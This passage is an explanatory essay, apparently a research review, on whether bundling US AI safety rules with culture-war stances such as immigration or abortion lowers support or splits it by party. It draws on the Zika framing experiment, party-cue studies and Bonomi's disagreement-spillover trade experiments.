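# Does tying AI safety policy to culture-war issues split public support by party?

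## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

In the United States, most voters in both parties favour safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence when pollsters ask about the rules alone. Some advocates of such rules fear that this agreement would not last if the rules were tied to moral and cultural disputes. The strong form of the claim is that attaching an AI safety rule to a position on a culture-war issue turns people who reject that position against the rule, without increasing support among people who agree with it. Because the two parties take opposite sides on the issue, most of the lost support would come from one party, and a rule that both parties supported would become one party's rule.

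*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns people in the field that airing their opinions on immigration or feminism makes them less credible to anyone who does not already agree. A comment beneath it adds that the habit brings "no real benefit to your main cause". According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, made a milder appeal in a May 2026 op-ed, urging left and right to avoid partisan fights over catastrophic AI risk.

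The claim can fail in several ways. Listeners might dislike the social content without changing their opinion of the rule. Some might turn against the rule while an equal number of others come to support it. Or the rule might lose supporters in both parties alike, which would lower overall support without splitting it by party.

### What the terms cover

AI safety policy means rules meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as testing before release, incident reporting, licensing and the ability to shut a system down. Members of Congress on both the left and the right have proposed such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed three proposals in the Senate that September: Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from his fellow Republican Josh Hawley, and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from Bernie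 Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The same week, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would also place a duty of care on AI companies. The term excludes rules about copyright, layoffs or electricity prices, even when they are in the same bill.

A culture-war issue is a dispute over morals or group identity on which the two parties take opposing sides, such as abortion, transgender rights, race-conscious policy or immigration. Many political fights are not culture-war issues. For example, politicians argue bitterly about the draft Stan described, which would override state AI laws, but they are arguing over which level of government should be in charge.

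Bundling means presenting two policies together, in one bill, one message or one public campaign. The plainest case is a bill, such as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released as a discussion draft in March 2026. According to her office's release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. It would also require outside audits for political discrimination, which the release presents as protection for conservatives, and write into law President Trump's order against "woke AI" in the federal government. In an earlier summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, her office said that no developer could deploy an advanced system before meeting the evaluation programme's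 requirements.

A politician's statement about a bill can expose voters to a culture-war issue that the bill does not address. One week after Blackburn's release, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centres until Congress passes national safeguards. Ocasio-Cortez's statement, published by Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with the immigration enforcement agency ICE using AI companies to surveil Americans. Two sentences later, she asks for a framework to address the "existential harm AI poses to our society". The law firm Steptoe's summary of the bill, in its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), does not mention immigration. It lists federal review of AI products before release, a share of the economic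 gains for workers, and limits on energy costs and environmental damage.

The loosest kind of bundling happens through an advocate's public record. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist known for his campaign against immigration, and the lawyer Mike Davis endorsed Blackburn's bill in a joint statement carried by Capitol Releases, praising it for forcing "real guardrails" on Big Tech. The statement also attacked "bias mandates", so it was itself a bundled message. But even a statement only about guardrails would have reached people who know where Bannon stands on immigration. The LessWrong essay is mostly about this kind of bundling, since it criticizes what AI safety figures post on social media between their appearances as experts.

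### What to measure

Package support is support for the whole bundle, measured with one question. Component support is support for one policy inside the bundle, measured separately. A Republican who favours testing AI systems but dislikes an immigration clause in the same bill may well tell a pollster they oppose the bill without having changed their mind about testing. So a fall in package support does not show that opposition has spread from one policy to the other, which is the strong claim. Package support still matters to a senator deciding how to vote on the bill. Component support matters more if the sponsors later drop the clause and reintroduce the testing rule alone, because only a fall in component support would carry over to the new bill.

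In *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), the economist Giampaolo Bonomi provides useful terms for this question, along with experiments in which a speaker recommends an economic policy and, in some versions, also takes a stance on a moral issue. A disagreement spillover is a fall in support for a policy because its advocate takes a stance on another issue that the listener rejects. An agreement spillover is a rise in support because the listener shares that stance. Backlash is a stronger effect than a disagreement spillover, in which the listener ends up less favourable to the policy than if they had heard no message. Combining a good argument for a rule with a stance on another issue can therefore weaken the argument without causing backlash, if the listener ends up roughly where they began.

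Overall support and the partisan gap also need to be considered separately. The partisan gap is the difference in support between Democrats and Republicans, in percentage points. If support for a rule falls by the same amount in both parties, overall support falls but the gap doesn't change. The gap can grow a lot with no change in overall support if support falls in one party and rises in the other.

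Then there is the word "asymmetric", which can mean three things in this debate:

- Opposition spreads more than support. Listeners who reject the social stance move away from the rule, and listeners who share it do not move towards it by as much.
- One party reacts more than the other. Republicans might punish a rule for left-coded content (content that listeners associate with the left) more than Democrats punish it for right-coded content.
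- Social issues affect technical ones but not the reverse. An advocate's stance on abortion changes opinions about AI testing, while the advocate's stance on AI testing leaves opinions about abortion alone.

The strong claim requires only that opposition spread more than support, so it would hold even if the two parties were equally sensitive. Bonomi's results fit this pattern. Disagreeing with a speaker about abortion weakened the influence of the speaker's advice on a trade treaty, and agreeing did not strengthen it, among both pro-life and pro-choice respondents. The treaty had little effect on opinions about abortion. These experiments show that the three asymmetries need not occur together, but because they concerned trade and taxes, they leave open which would appear with AI.

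### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a country has two parties of equal size and a rule that requires companies to test AI systems before release. When the rule is presented alone, 85% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans support it. Adding contested social content lowers support by 13 points in the party that dislikes the content. Bonomi measured a fall of about this size in one comparison, among people who disagreed with the speaker about abortion, but the figure here only illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. The last two rows add a gain of 13 points in the party that likes the content.

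| How advocates present the testing rule | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 85% | 80% | 5, Democrats higher | 82.5% |
| With left-coded content, losses only | 85% | 67% | 18, Democrats higher | 76% |
| With right-coded content, losses only | 72% | 80% | 8, Republicans higher | 76% |
| With left-coded content, equal gains and losses | 98% | 67% | 31, Democrats higher | 82.5% |
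| With right-coded content, equal gains and losses | 72% | 93% | 21, Republicans higher | 82.5% |

If the content loses supporters and gains none, overall support falls by 6.5 points whichever side it comes from. The party gap is 18 points in one case and 8 in the other only because Democrats started 5 points ahead. A researcher who looked only at the gaps might conclude that Republicans are more sensitive, even though both parties react identically in this example.

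Surprisingly, the partisan gap is wider in the rows with equal gains and losses, even though total support doesn't change. A split by party is therefore not evidence of asymmetry. With asymmetry, total support also falls, because the advocate loses supporters on one side and gains none on the other. In the symmetric rows, Democratic support reaches 98%. When support starts this high, there may be a ceiling effect, meaning there is little room for a measurable gain. An experiment could then find losses without gains even if agreement does make people more enthusiastic.

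The table makes the claim look stronger by assuming that every Republican opposes left-coded content and every Democrat favors it. If instead 80% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats reject the content, and support drops by 13 points among those who reject it in either party, Republican support falls by 10.4 points to 69.6% and Democratic support falls by 2.6 points to 82.4%. The gap is then 12.8 points, compared with 18 in the table, while overall support is still 76%. How much a bundle splits the parties therefore depends on how closely views on the social issue follow party lines, and a study that sorts people by their views on abortion does not directly measure a partisan gap.

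### Why experiments, and why a poll is not enough

In a randomised survey experiment, respondents are randomly assigned to read different versions of a message. Half might read an argument for the testing rule, and the other half the same argument with a sentence on immigration added. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, age, trust in government and everything else, including traits the survey didn't measure. If support for the rule then differs by more than chance would explain, the added sentence caused the difference.

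To study spillovers the researcher must also know who agrees with the social stance, and must ask *before* showing the message, since the message could change the answer. Bonomi's main experiment did this. Respondents first gave their view on abortion. Chance then put them in one of seven groups: one read nothing, two read a message for or against US membership of the Trans-Pacific trade pact, and four read one of those messages with a pro-life or pro-choice stance attached. Everyone then gave an opinion on the pact. For a message in favour of a policy, the comparison between the bundled and unbundled versions comes down to

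$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau_A A_i + \tau_M M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ supports the policy and 0 if not, $A_i$ is 1 if the person read a bundle whose moral stance they share, $M_i$ is 1 if they read a bundle whose moral stance they reject, and $\varepsilon_i$ collects everything else about the person. The share of supporters among those who read the policy message alone is $\alpha$. The strong claim predicts a negative $\tau_M$ and a $\tau_A$ of about zero. Perfect symmetry would make $\tau_A$ equal to $-\tau_M$.

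The group that reads nothing makes it possible to detect backlash, which a comparison between two messages cannot do. Other versions help identify the cause. Bonomi had some respondents read the abortion stance with no trade content, to check whether merely thinking about abortion changes opinions on trade. In a follow-up, some respondents learned that the two statements came from different speakers. The follow-up also described every speaker as unaffiliated with any party. Otherwise, respondents might use the abortion stance as a party cue (information about which party or party leader backs a policy), guessing the speaker's party and following their own.

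How much a test can show depends on its sample size. If 500 Republicans read each version, and support is 80% for one and 67% for the other, the 13-point drop has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. With 100 Republicans per version, the margin is about 12 points, and the drop is barely distinguishable from chance. Small samples can also make it look as if agreement adds nothing, because a real gain of 4 or 5 points will often go undetected. A convincing test has to compare the size of the gain with the size of the loss, not just find that one is statistically significant and the other is not.

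A poll alone cannot establish any of this. Suppose Republican support for the testing rule is 80% in March, a senator adds left-coded content to it in June, and support is 67% in October. That content may have caused the drop. But a Republican president may have come out against the rule in August, or companies may have paid for advertisements against it. Some Republicans who liked the rule may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Lost Republican support may also lead to bundling, because a senator whose Republican co-sponsors have already left has less reason to keep left-coded content out of the bill. A poll can show whether there is cross-party support to lose, and a pollster who gives two wordings to randomly chosen halves of the sample is running an experiment.

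Experiments don't measure whether people would notice a bundled message outside the study. Respondents read it because a researcher put it in front of them, and they usually answer within minutes, before any opponent or party leader has replied. Most voters will never read Blackburn's draft, and those who hear of it may hear about only the audits or only the testing.

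## How a new risk becomes divisive when it is tied to a contested issue

Most hazards do not divide Americans by politics. *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, by Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risk, illustrates this with a 2014 survey in which 1,800 people rated nine risks. Kahan compared their ratings with their political outlook, on a scale from strongly liberal Democrats to strongly conservative Republicans. For global warming, private gun ownership and fracking, the correlation was between −0.50 and −0.65, meaning that people further to the right tended to see much less danger. For the other six, including nanotechnology, genetically modified food and radio waves from mobile phones, the correlation was never stronger than −0.11, which is close to zero.

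Kahan criticises researchers for studying the few risks that divide the public and neglecting the many that don't, a mistake he calls "ignoring the denominator". Explanations for the disputed risks often fit the undisputed ones just as well. About half of Americans wrongly answer that atoms are smaller than electrons, yet the parties do not fight over medical X-rays, so ignorance of science can't explain the divide over climate change. Misleading campaigns are not enough either. Supporters of labels on genetically modified food spent $25 million on referendums in three liberal states and lost them all, and after twenty years of agitation only a quarter of Americans realised they had ever eaten such food. Ignorance and alarm about advanced AI would therefore not split voters by party on their own. Kahan suggests that a risk becomes divisive when people come to associate it with a quarrel between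 groups.

### Identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with those of a group that matters to them. In Kahan's account, it grows out of a habit that normally works well. Nobody can check the science behind every hazard, so people rely on those they know and trust, who are mostly like themselves. When doctors, neighbours and relatives in every group treat a new vaccine as routine, the whole country reaches the same conclusion about it.

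A new risk starts to become divisive when people associate it with one side of a contested issue. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, attribute this to inflammatory phrases that link a danger to a disputed idea of how people should live, and that one group uses to shame another. People who hear these phrases have a feeling about the risk before they know much about it. According to research on the affect heuristic, they base their estimates of the costs, the benefits and the usefulness of a remedy on that feeling. They then accept studies that fit the feeling and look for flaws in those that don't.

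Adopting their group's view of a risk can serve people quite well. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but friends and colleagues may lose respect for a voter whose opinion they reject. Kahan and colleagues conclude that the habit is rational for each person but disastrous for everyone collectively. They also expect it to be strongest in people who reason well, because those people are better at finding reasons to support their group's view. If so, explaining an AI risk more clearly would do little to persuade listeners who have already decided that it is the other side's cause.

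The hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines illustrate the theory. Both viruses spread through sex and cause cancer, and doctors once gave both vaccines in adolescence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by Political Advocacy Groups May Jeopardize Public Understanding of Zika* recounts that health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to states' lists of vaccines required for school, and most parents first heard of it from a paediatrician. The maker of the HPV vaccine instead campaigned for state legislatures to make it compulsory. Parents learned about it from political news, where commentators were calling it the "slut shot", and legislators in dozens of states rejected the mandate. The comparison can't isolate the cause of the different reactions, because the HPV campaign also had an obvious commercial motive and concerned only girls. Supporters of AI rules would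 also struggle to follow the hepatitis B example, since a licensing law would have to go through a legislature however carefully they talked about it.

### The Zika experiment

In spring 2016, the Zika virus was close to an ideal test of whether a new risk becomes divisive when it is tied to a contested issue. Americans had heard of the virus, and five months of Annenberg surveys had found no meaningful division over it by ideology or religion. Advocates had just begun tying it to their own causes, with some columnists blaming its spread on illegal immigration and some environmentalists blaming global warming. Kahan and colleagues recruited 2,400 US adults through the polling firm YouGov and had each of them read one of three news stories.

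All three stories contained the same accurate health information. They reported that researchers had linked the Zika epidemic in Brazil to microcephaly, a birth defect that leaves babies with abnormally small heads, and gave the official advice on sex and pregnancy. The first story covered only public health. The second opened with a warning from a group called Save our Planet that global warming could carry the mosquitoes north. In the third, a group called Protect America's Borders blamed illegal immigrants, and the story listed Zika alongside crime and welfare costs as harms they cause.

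The researchers used twelve questions to place people on two scales of cultural worldview. The first, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, included items such as whether the country has "gone too far in pushing equal rights". The second, from individualism to communitarianism, included items such as whether government "interferes far too much in our everyday lives". The researchers mainly compared hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, because the former tend to worry about immigration and doubt the dangers of climate change, while the latter tend to do the reverse.

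After reading, respondents said how much risk Zika posed to health in the United States and how worried they were that it would spread to where they lived. The table combines the two answers into one concern score, measured in standard deviations, with zero as the average. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.12.

| Worldview | Health story | Global warming story | Immigration story |
|---|---|---|---|
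| Hierarchical individualist | −0.20 | −0.49 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | +0.13 | −0.08 | +0.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

After the health story, egalitarian communitarians were more concerned about Zika than hierarchical individualists, by 0.45. The global warming story widened the gap to about 0.75. The immigration story reversed it, leaving hierarchical individualists more concerned by about 0.2. Since which group was more concerned depended on the story, the difference can't have come from Zika itself.

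Compared with the health story, the two bundled stories had different effects on overall concern. The global warming story lowered concern by 0.29 among hierarchical individualists and did not raise it among egalitarian communitarians, and average concern in the whole sample fell by 0.12. This is the pattern the strong claim predicts. The immigration story raised concern by 0.36 in one group and lowered it by 0.31 in the other, so the average hardly changed.

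The bundled stories also made people slightly worse at answering sixteen factual questions about Zika, by 0.12 standard deviations. Some mistakes matched the feeling the story had aroused. People in the two main groups were more likely to believe, wrongly, that Europe had an outbreak when they had read the story that made alarm fit their group's outlook. Kahan and colleagues estimated this increase at 27 percentage points for people modestly above average in science comprehension, and only 3 or 4 points for average people. This difference is one of the paper's less secure findings, because the extra terms that capture it in the statistical model are barely significant, so it offers only tentative support for the idea that good reasoners are the most partisan.

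The experiment also measured support for policies, which did not change. Hierarchical individualists were less supportive of measures against Zika than egalitarian communitarians whichever story they read, and neither bundled story changed the difference. Most answers were near the top of the scale, which could more easily hide a rise in support than a fall. Hierarchical individualists who read about global warming became less worried about the disease but did not turn against a vaccine programme, although the scale left plenty of room for their support to drop. The policy questions ranged from vaccine development to limits on immigration, so averaging them could have hidden a change on one of them.

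Kahan and colleagues give the null result little weight because they expect a change in feeling to affect policy opinions after repeated exposure, and their readers saw only one story, once. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The study is the closest analogue available for AI safety policy because it began with a technical, frightening and unfamiliar risk that had not yet divided the public, and it kept the information about that risk constant while changing the issue linked to it. Voters' high support for AI safety rules also resembles the support for action on Zika. Two differences limit how far the result carries over. First, the study's main result concerns divisions by worldview, which is not the same as party. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a left–right scale based on ideology and party, only the immigration story divided people more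 than the health story did, and the global warming story produced no clear partisan gap. Second, the study shows a change in concern about the risk, whereas a senator counting votes cares about support for the rule.

### Party cues as a second route

The two advocacy groups in the Zika stories may simply have acted as party cues. Save our Planet sounds Democratic and Protect America's Borders sounds Republican, so readers could have guessed which party was worried about Zika and followed their own. People can adopt their party's position as a shortcut or out of loyalty, even if they see no threat to their way of life.

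Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), showed how powerful party cues can be. In the first of four studies, 79 strongly partisan students read what looked like a newspaper report on a welfare proposal. The generous version paid almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 and offered almost nothing else. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, liberals gave an average of 5.46 to plans that Democrats supported and 3.15 to plans that Democrats opposed, whether the plans were generous or harsh. Conservatives gave 5.49 to Republican plans and 2.69 to Democratic ones. Yet the students said the proposal's details and their own philosophy had influenced them far more than the parties had.

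In Cohen's fourth study, a party cue changed what students thought a policy was. Liberal students read about a job-training programme that liberals normally liked, and some also learned that Democrats opposed it. Their support fell from 4.97 to 3.67. They also rated the programme as more conservative, and when listing their thoughts they were more likely to imagine menial work and less likely to imagine good wages. The students were then asked to write an editorial for what they believed was a real policy institute. Of those who had heard nothing about the parties, 76% supported the programme, while 71% of those who knew of the Democrats' opposition argued against it. By analogy, a voter who hears that the other party wants AI testing might start to picture censors doing it instead of engineers. But the groups were small and Cohen picked most of the students for their strong views, so the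 size of the effect is a poor guide to the whole electorate.

Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, found that people rely less on party cues when a policy is plainly liberal or plainly conservative. A London School of Economics blog post (2019) gives an example: Democratic respondents supported either sales or income taxes, depending on which their party favored, until they learned that sales taxes fall harder on the poor. Barber and Pope (2024), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, surveyed the same people twice and found that a cue's effect depended on how important they had considered the issue beforehand. A rule on testing AI models before release is unfamiliar to most voters and has no obvious ideological direction, so party cues should have a strong effect on opinion about it.

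Social content can work as a hidden party cue because culture-war issues are a good guide to party. *How Voters Form Left-Right Images of Parties* sets out a theory in which people weigh each clue by how often it has gone with what they want to know, whether or not one causes the other. If four in five of the politicians who talk about immigration in a certain way are Republicans, a listener can be fairly sure of a speaker's party after one sentence, and can then guess which party wants the AI rule even if the speaker never mentions a party. Policy details may give the same kind of hint. According to the NOMIS Foundation's account of recent work on party cues, some people search policy information for signs of what their own group favours.

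Kahan and colleagues considered this explanation of their Zika results and gave two reasons to doubt it. First, left–right outlook reproduced the effect of the immigration story but not the whole pattern. Second, people who think hard should rely less on a shortcut, yet the effects were strongest among people who were good at science. The second argument has since weakened. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. If thinking harder doesn't protect people from party cues, the strong effects among people who were good at science don't rule out party as the cause.

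If contested content reduces support for an AI rule mainly by associating it with one party, prominent sponsors from both parties might win back much of that support. If the content makes the rule feel like an insult to listeners' way of life, adding a sponsor from their own party may not help, and they might see that sponsor as a traitor.

### Bias or reasonable distrust?

Both routes make the listener sound unreasonable, and the main objection to this research is that the listener may be nothing of the kind. Someone who is wrong about one thing is more likely to be wrong about another. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI expert is a careful thinker. Careful thinkers, the voter assumes, are right 90% of the time and careless ones half the time. The expert then makes a claim about immigration that the voter is sure is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising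 a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the expert is careful falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

and the chance that the expert is right about AI testing falls from 78% to 63%. Group loyalty plays no part in this calculation. The voter may be mistaken about immigration, and may overestimate how far carelessness carries from one subject to another, but given those beliefs the loss of trust is sensible.

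A drop in support after a bundled message fits this calculation and identity-protective cognition equally well. Cohen's results can be read the same way, because a student who doesn't know what a decent welfare payment is might reasonably defer to lawmakers who share their values. The objection is weaker for Cohen's third study, where students could see two policies side by side and conservatives still preferred the generous one that Republicans had backed.

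Reasonable updating could explain part of the Zika experiment's effect in a way that might not apply to AI. One of the concern questions asked whether the virus would spread to where the respondent lived. Someone who doubts that the planet is warming, and who has just read that warming will spread Zika, has some reason to think it *won't* spread, because warming was part of the case for the risk. A similar inference would be harder to defend for AI, since an advocate's opinion of immigration enforcement usually has no bearing on whether an AI system is dangerous.

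One Zika result does look more like a product of feeling than of inference. Readers modestly above average in science comprehension were 21 points more likely to agree that an infected person always notices symptoms soon afterwards when they had read the story that made alarm about Zika fit their group's outlook. That belief understates the danger, because an infected man with no symptoms who held it could assume he was safe and infect a pregnant partner. People reasoning consistently from the belief that Zika was a serious threat would have little cause to accept it, so these readers seem to have agreed because it sounded alarming. But this result comes from the same fragile part of the analysis as the result on the false belief about Europe.

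Separating the two explanations requires a design that varies the argument and the group signal independently. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, ran such an experiment on a large scale, with 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some respondents read a message, some learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and some got both. The logic of the comparison is

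$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 (M \times C)$$

where $Y$ is agreement with the message's position, $M$ is 1 for people who read the message, and $C$ is 1 for people who learned of their leader's opposition. The message should raise agreement, so $\beta_1$ is positive, and the leader should lower it, so $\beta_2$ is negative. If loyalty made people resist the evidence, the message would lose force when the leader disagreed, and $\beta_3$ would be negative.

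Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that an argument persuaded people just as well when their own party's leader had contradicted it. The leaders also moved opinion, often by more than the arguments did. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combining them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and got the same results, which makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, though they did not collect a new sample.

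This result is a serious problem for the idea that party loyalty closes people's minds. It doesn't show why the leaders moved opinion, since trust in a leader's judgment and plain loyalty would produce the same $\beta_2$. The respondents also saw only bare statements of a leader's position, without the scorn that Kahan and colleagues think triggers identity protection. For AI, the result implies that an argument for testing that raises support among Republicans by five points might still do so after a Republican leader opposes testing. Total support could still fall if the leader's opposition lowers it by more than five points.

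An advocate who wants to know whether contested content will lose supporters doesn't need to settle whether voters are biased, because reasonable distrust drives supporters away too. The answer matters more for winning them back. Voters who have only lost faith in one messenger should listen to another they trust, but voters who now see the risk itself as the other side's cause may discount anyone who raises it.

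### Conflict between groups without a message

Recent experiments have removed the messenger. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) gave respondents no news or arguments. They asked 12,960 Americans about ten political issues, five economic and five cultural, and about which group they and people like them found most threatening. The main list of cultural enemies included evangelicals, gun-rights supporters, Black Lives Matter supporters and "cancel culture activists", and the economic list included billionaires who evade taxes, trade union activists and people who claim welfare when they could work. A control group gave its opinions before choosing enemies. The other respondents chose an enemy from one of the lists and described their own side and the threat before giving their opinions.

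Thinking about the enemy first widened disagreement. On an index of all ten issues, the gap between cultural progressives and cultural conservatives grew by 10% when people thought about the cultural enemy first, and the gap between the economic camps grew by 20% when they thought about the economic enemy first. Across the types of question where the effect was clear, the increase ranged from 8% to 35%. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for party affiliation, and it also appeared among independents, so group conflict seems able to divide people without acting as a party cue.

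The effect also spread from cultural issues to economic ones. Choosing a cultural enemy raised the standard deviation of economic opinions, a measure of how far apart people are, from 1.99 to 2.18 on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation of cultural opinions rose less, from 2.43 to 2.49, and the gap between the two camps on cultural policies such as abortion did not grow by a statistically significant amount. So a reminder of the culture war divided people over taxes and inequality at least as much as over cultural issues. An AI safety rule tied to the culture war would be in the same position as those economic issues.

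The effect on AI may be smaller, however, because group conflict mostly exaggerated differences that were already there. After people had thought about a cultural enemy, each camp's average opinion moved about 0.06 points further out for every point by which the two camps had disagreed in the control group. Camps three points apart on an issue would each shift by about 0.17 points, while camps half a point apart, as they might be on a popular testing rule, would each shift by about 0.03, too little to notice. The half-point estimate is an extrapolation, because even on the study's least divisive issue the camps were more than a point apart. Some people also moved closer together. Among those who expected their own side and the enemy to disagree about few of the ten issues, the gap was 39% smaller than among comparable people in the control group.

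Conflict can also make people distrust their opponents without changing any policy opinion. Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, asked people in ten Western countries to write about cultural debates, economic debates or something non-political. Writing about either kind of debate increased distrust of the other party's supporters. In the cultural group, people who chose to write about immigration expressed by far the most distrust, mainly because of right-wing respondents. Some of that difference may have existed beforehand, because the researchers assigned only the general topic and respondents chose immigration. If the topic does cause the distrust, advocates who raise immigration while arguing for AI testing would give listeners a reason to distrust them.

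## How disagreement on a social issue spreads to other policies in the same message

Distrust of a speaker matters for policy only if people also turn against what the speaker proposes. Testing this requires keeping the argument for a policy the same and changing only the advocate's other beliefs. Bonomi's experiments on trade and taxes did this and found a change in support for a policy, not just in worry about a risk, so they test the strong claim more directly than the Zika study.

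### The trade experiment

In the summer of 2024, Bonomi surveyed about 4,500 American adults through CloudResearch, which recruits vetted workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Roughly 3,000 took part in the main experiment, and the rest helped test explanations for its results. Another 2,000 people took part in a second study on the survey platform Prolific.

The trade pact in the main experiment was the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which the United States has not joined. Respondents first read a short description of the pact and of the abortion debate, and said whether they supported or opposed laws that place strict limits on abortion or make it illegal. Six groups then read a passage from what the survey called a political speech, and a seventh group read nothing more.

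The speaker either argued for the pact in two sentences, promising growth, new jobs and lower prices, or against it in three, warning of lost jobs and economic insecurity. In the four bundled versions, the speaker also took a stance on abortion, randomly placed just before or just after the trade argument. The pro-life speaker called the life of the unborn "a gift of God" and wanted abortion to be illegal or strongly discouraged by law. The pro-choice speaker wanted it allowed "with no restrictions" and called any attempt to dictate to women unacceptable. Respondents gave their opinion of the pact on a four-point scale, which the main analysis reduced to support or opposition.

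Bonomi estimated the effects of adding an abortion stance that the reader shares ($\tau_A$) or rejects ($\tau_M$). Each kind of trade advice had its own regression, so the estimates always compare people who read the same trade argument. Some versions also controlled for traits such as age, religion and party. When the speaker argues against the pact, a *positive* $\tau_M$ means that adding the rejected stance made the argument less persuasive, because more people still supported the pact.

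Researchers can't randomly assign people to agree with a speaker, but pooling the pro-choice and pro-life bundles lets the regression compare similar groups. Suppose that 75 of every 100 respondents are pro-choice, and that 100 people read a pro-choice bundle and 100 read a pro-life one. The people who agree with the speaker are 75 pro-choice readers of the pro-choice bundle and 25 pro-life readers of the pro-life bundle. The people who disagree are also 75 pro-choice and 25 pro-life. Both groups therefore have the same mix of moral views as the people who read the trade argument alone.

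### How much support a rejected stance cost

The table gives the change in support for the pact in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate about twice as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. The two figures without standard errors come from subtracting one column from the other.

| What respondents read | Compared with the same trade argument alone | Compared with no message |
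|---|---|---|
| For the pact, alone | | about +2 |
| For the pact, with a shared abortion stance | +2.4 (2.3) | +4.4 (2.9) |
| For the pact, with a rejected abortion stance | −12.8 (2.7) | −10.9 (3.3) |
| Against the pact, alone | | about −48 |
| Against the pact, with a shared abortion stance | −0.6 (3.3) | −48.3 (3.3) |
| Against the pact, with a rejected abortion stance | +20.3 (3.4) | −27.5 (3.5) |

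Bonomi found losses without gains whichever way the speaker argued on trade, and found the same when using all four points of the scale.

On its own, the argument against the pact cut support for it by about 48 points. When the speaker also took a stance on abortion that the listener rejected, the argument cut support by 27.5 points, a little under 60% as much. If the 48 points are treated as exact, the margin of error on that share runs from about 43% to 72%. An advocate in this position would do best to leave out abortion, but giving the combined speech would still be better than saying nothing.

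The argument for the pact backfired among people who rejected the speaker's abortion stance, leaving them 10.9 points less favourable to the pact than people who had read nothing. This backlash occurred among both pro-life and pro-choice respondents. But the argument on its own had raised support by only about 2 points, a gain small enough to be chance. Because the gain was so small, almost any detectable spillover from the disagreement would have pushed support below the starting point. The backlash therefore depended on the weakness of the argument as well as on the offence people took at the abortion stance.

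The argument for the pact had little effect partly because most people already agreed with it. In two other groups, asked about the pact before reading anything, 713 of 844 respondents (84%) supported it. If the no-message group started from the same level, a stance on the social issue that respondents rejected lowered support from about 86% to 74% when the speaker favoured the pact, and lowered opposition from about 63% to 43% when the speaker opposed it.

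Those two losses are almost identical when expressed as odds. The odds of following the advice fell from about 6.4:1 to about 2.8:1 among people who heard the case for the pact, and from about 1.7:1 to about 0.75:1 among people who heard the case against it. The rejected stance divided the odds by roughly 2.3 in each case. The popular position lost fewer percentage points only because the same change in odds moves a percentage less when it is close to 100.

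An AI testing rule resembles the pact in that most people favour it before hearing any argument. If rejecting an advocate's social views also divided the odds of supporting an AI testing rule by 2.3, a rule with 80% support would fall to about 64% among people who rejected those views. No experiment has shown that the same factor applies to AI. If it does, high initial support would not prevent the loss, and a good argument could do little to offset it when nearly everyone already agrees.

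Losses of this kind can also create a division where there was none. Bonomi found that people's views on abortion were at first only weakly related to their opinions of the pact, but could become much more strongly related after bundled messages. If only pro-life speakers back a pact, pro-choice listeners become less supportive while pro-life listeners don't change their minds, so support starts to split by views on abortion. If speakers on both sides of the abortion debate give bundled speeches for the pact, each side may lose listeners from the other, which lowers total support without necessarily dividing it.

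### Whether abortion itself, or party, explains the loss

Thinking about abortion alone did not seem to change opinions on trade. Bonomi tested a version of the pro-life passage without the trade section. Among both pro-life and pro-choice people, those who read it did not differ clearly in their opinions of the pact from those who read nothing. Bonomi did not run an equivalent test of the pro-choice passage.

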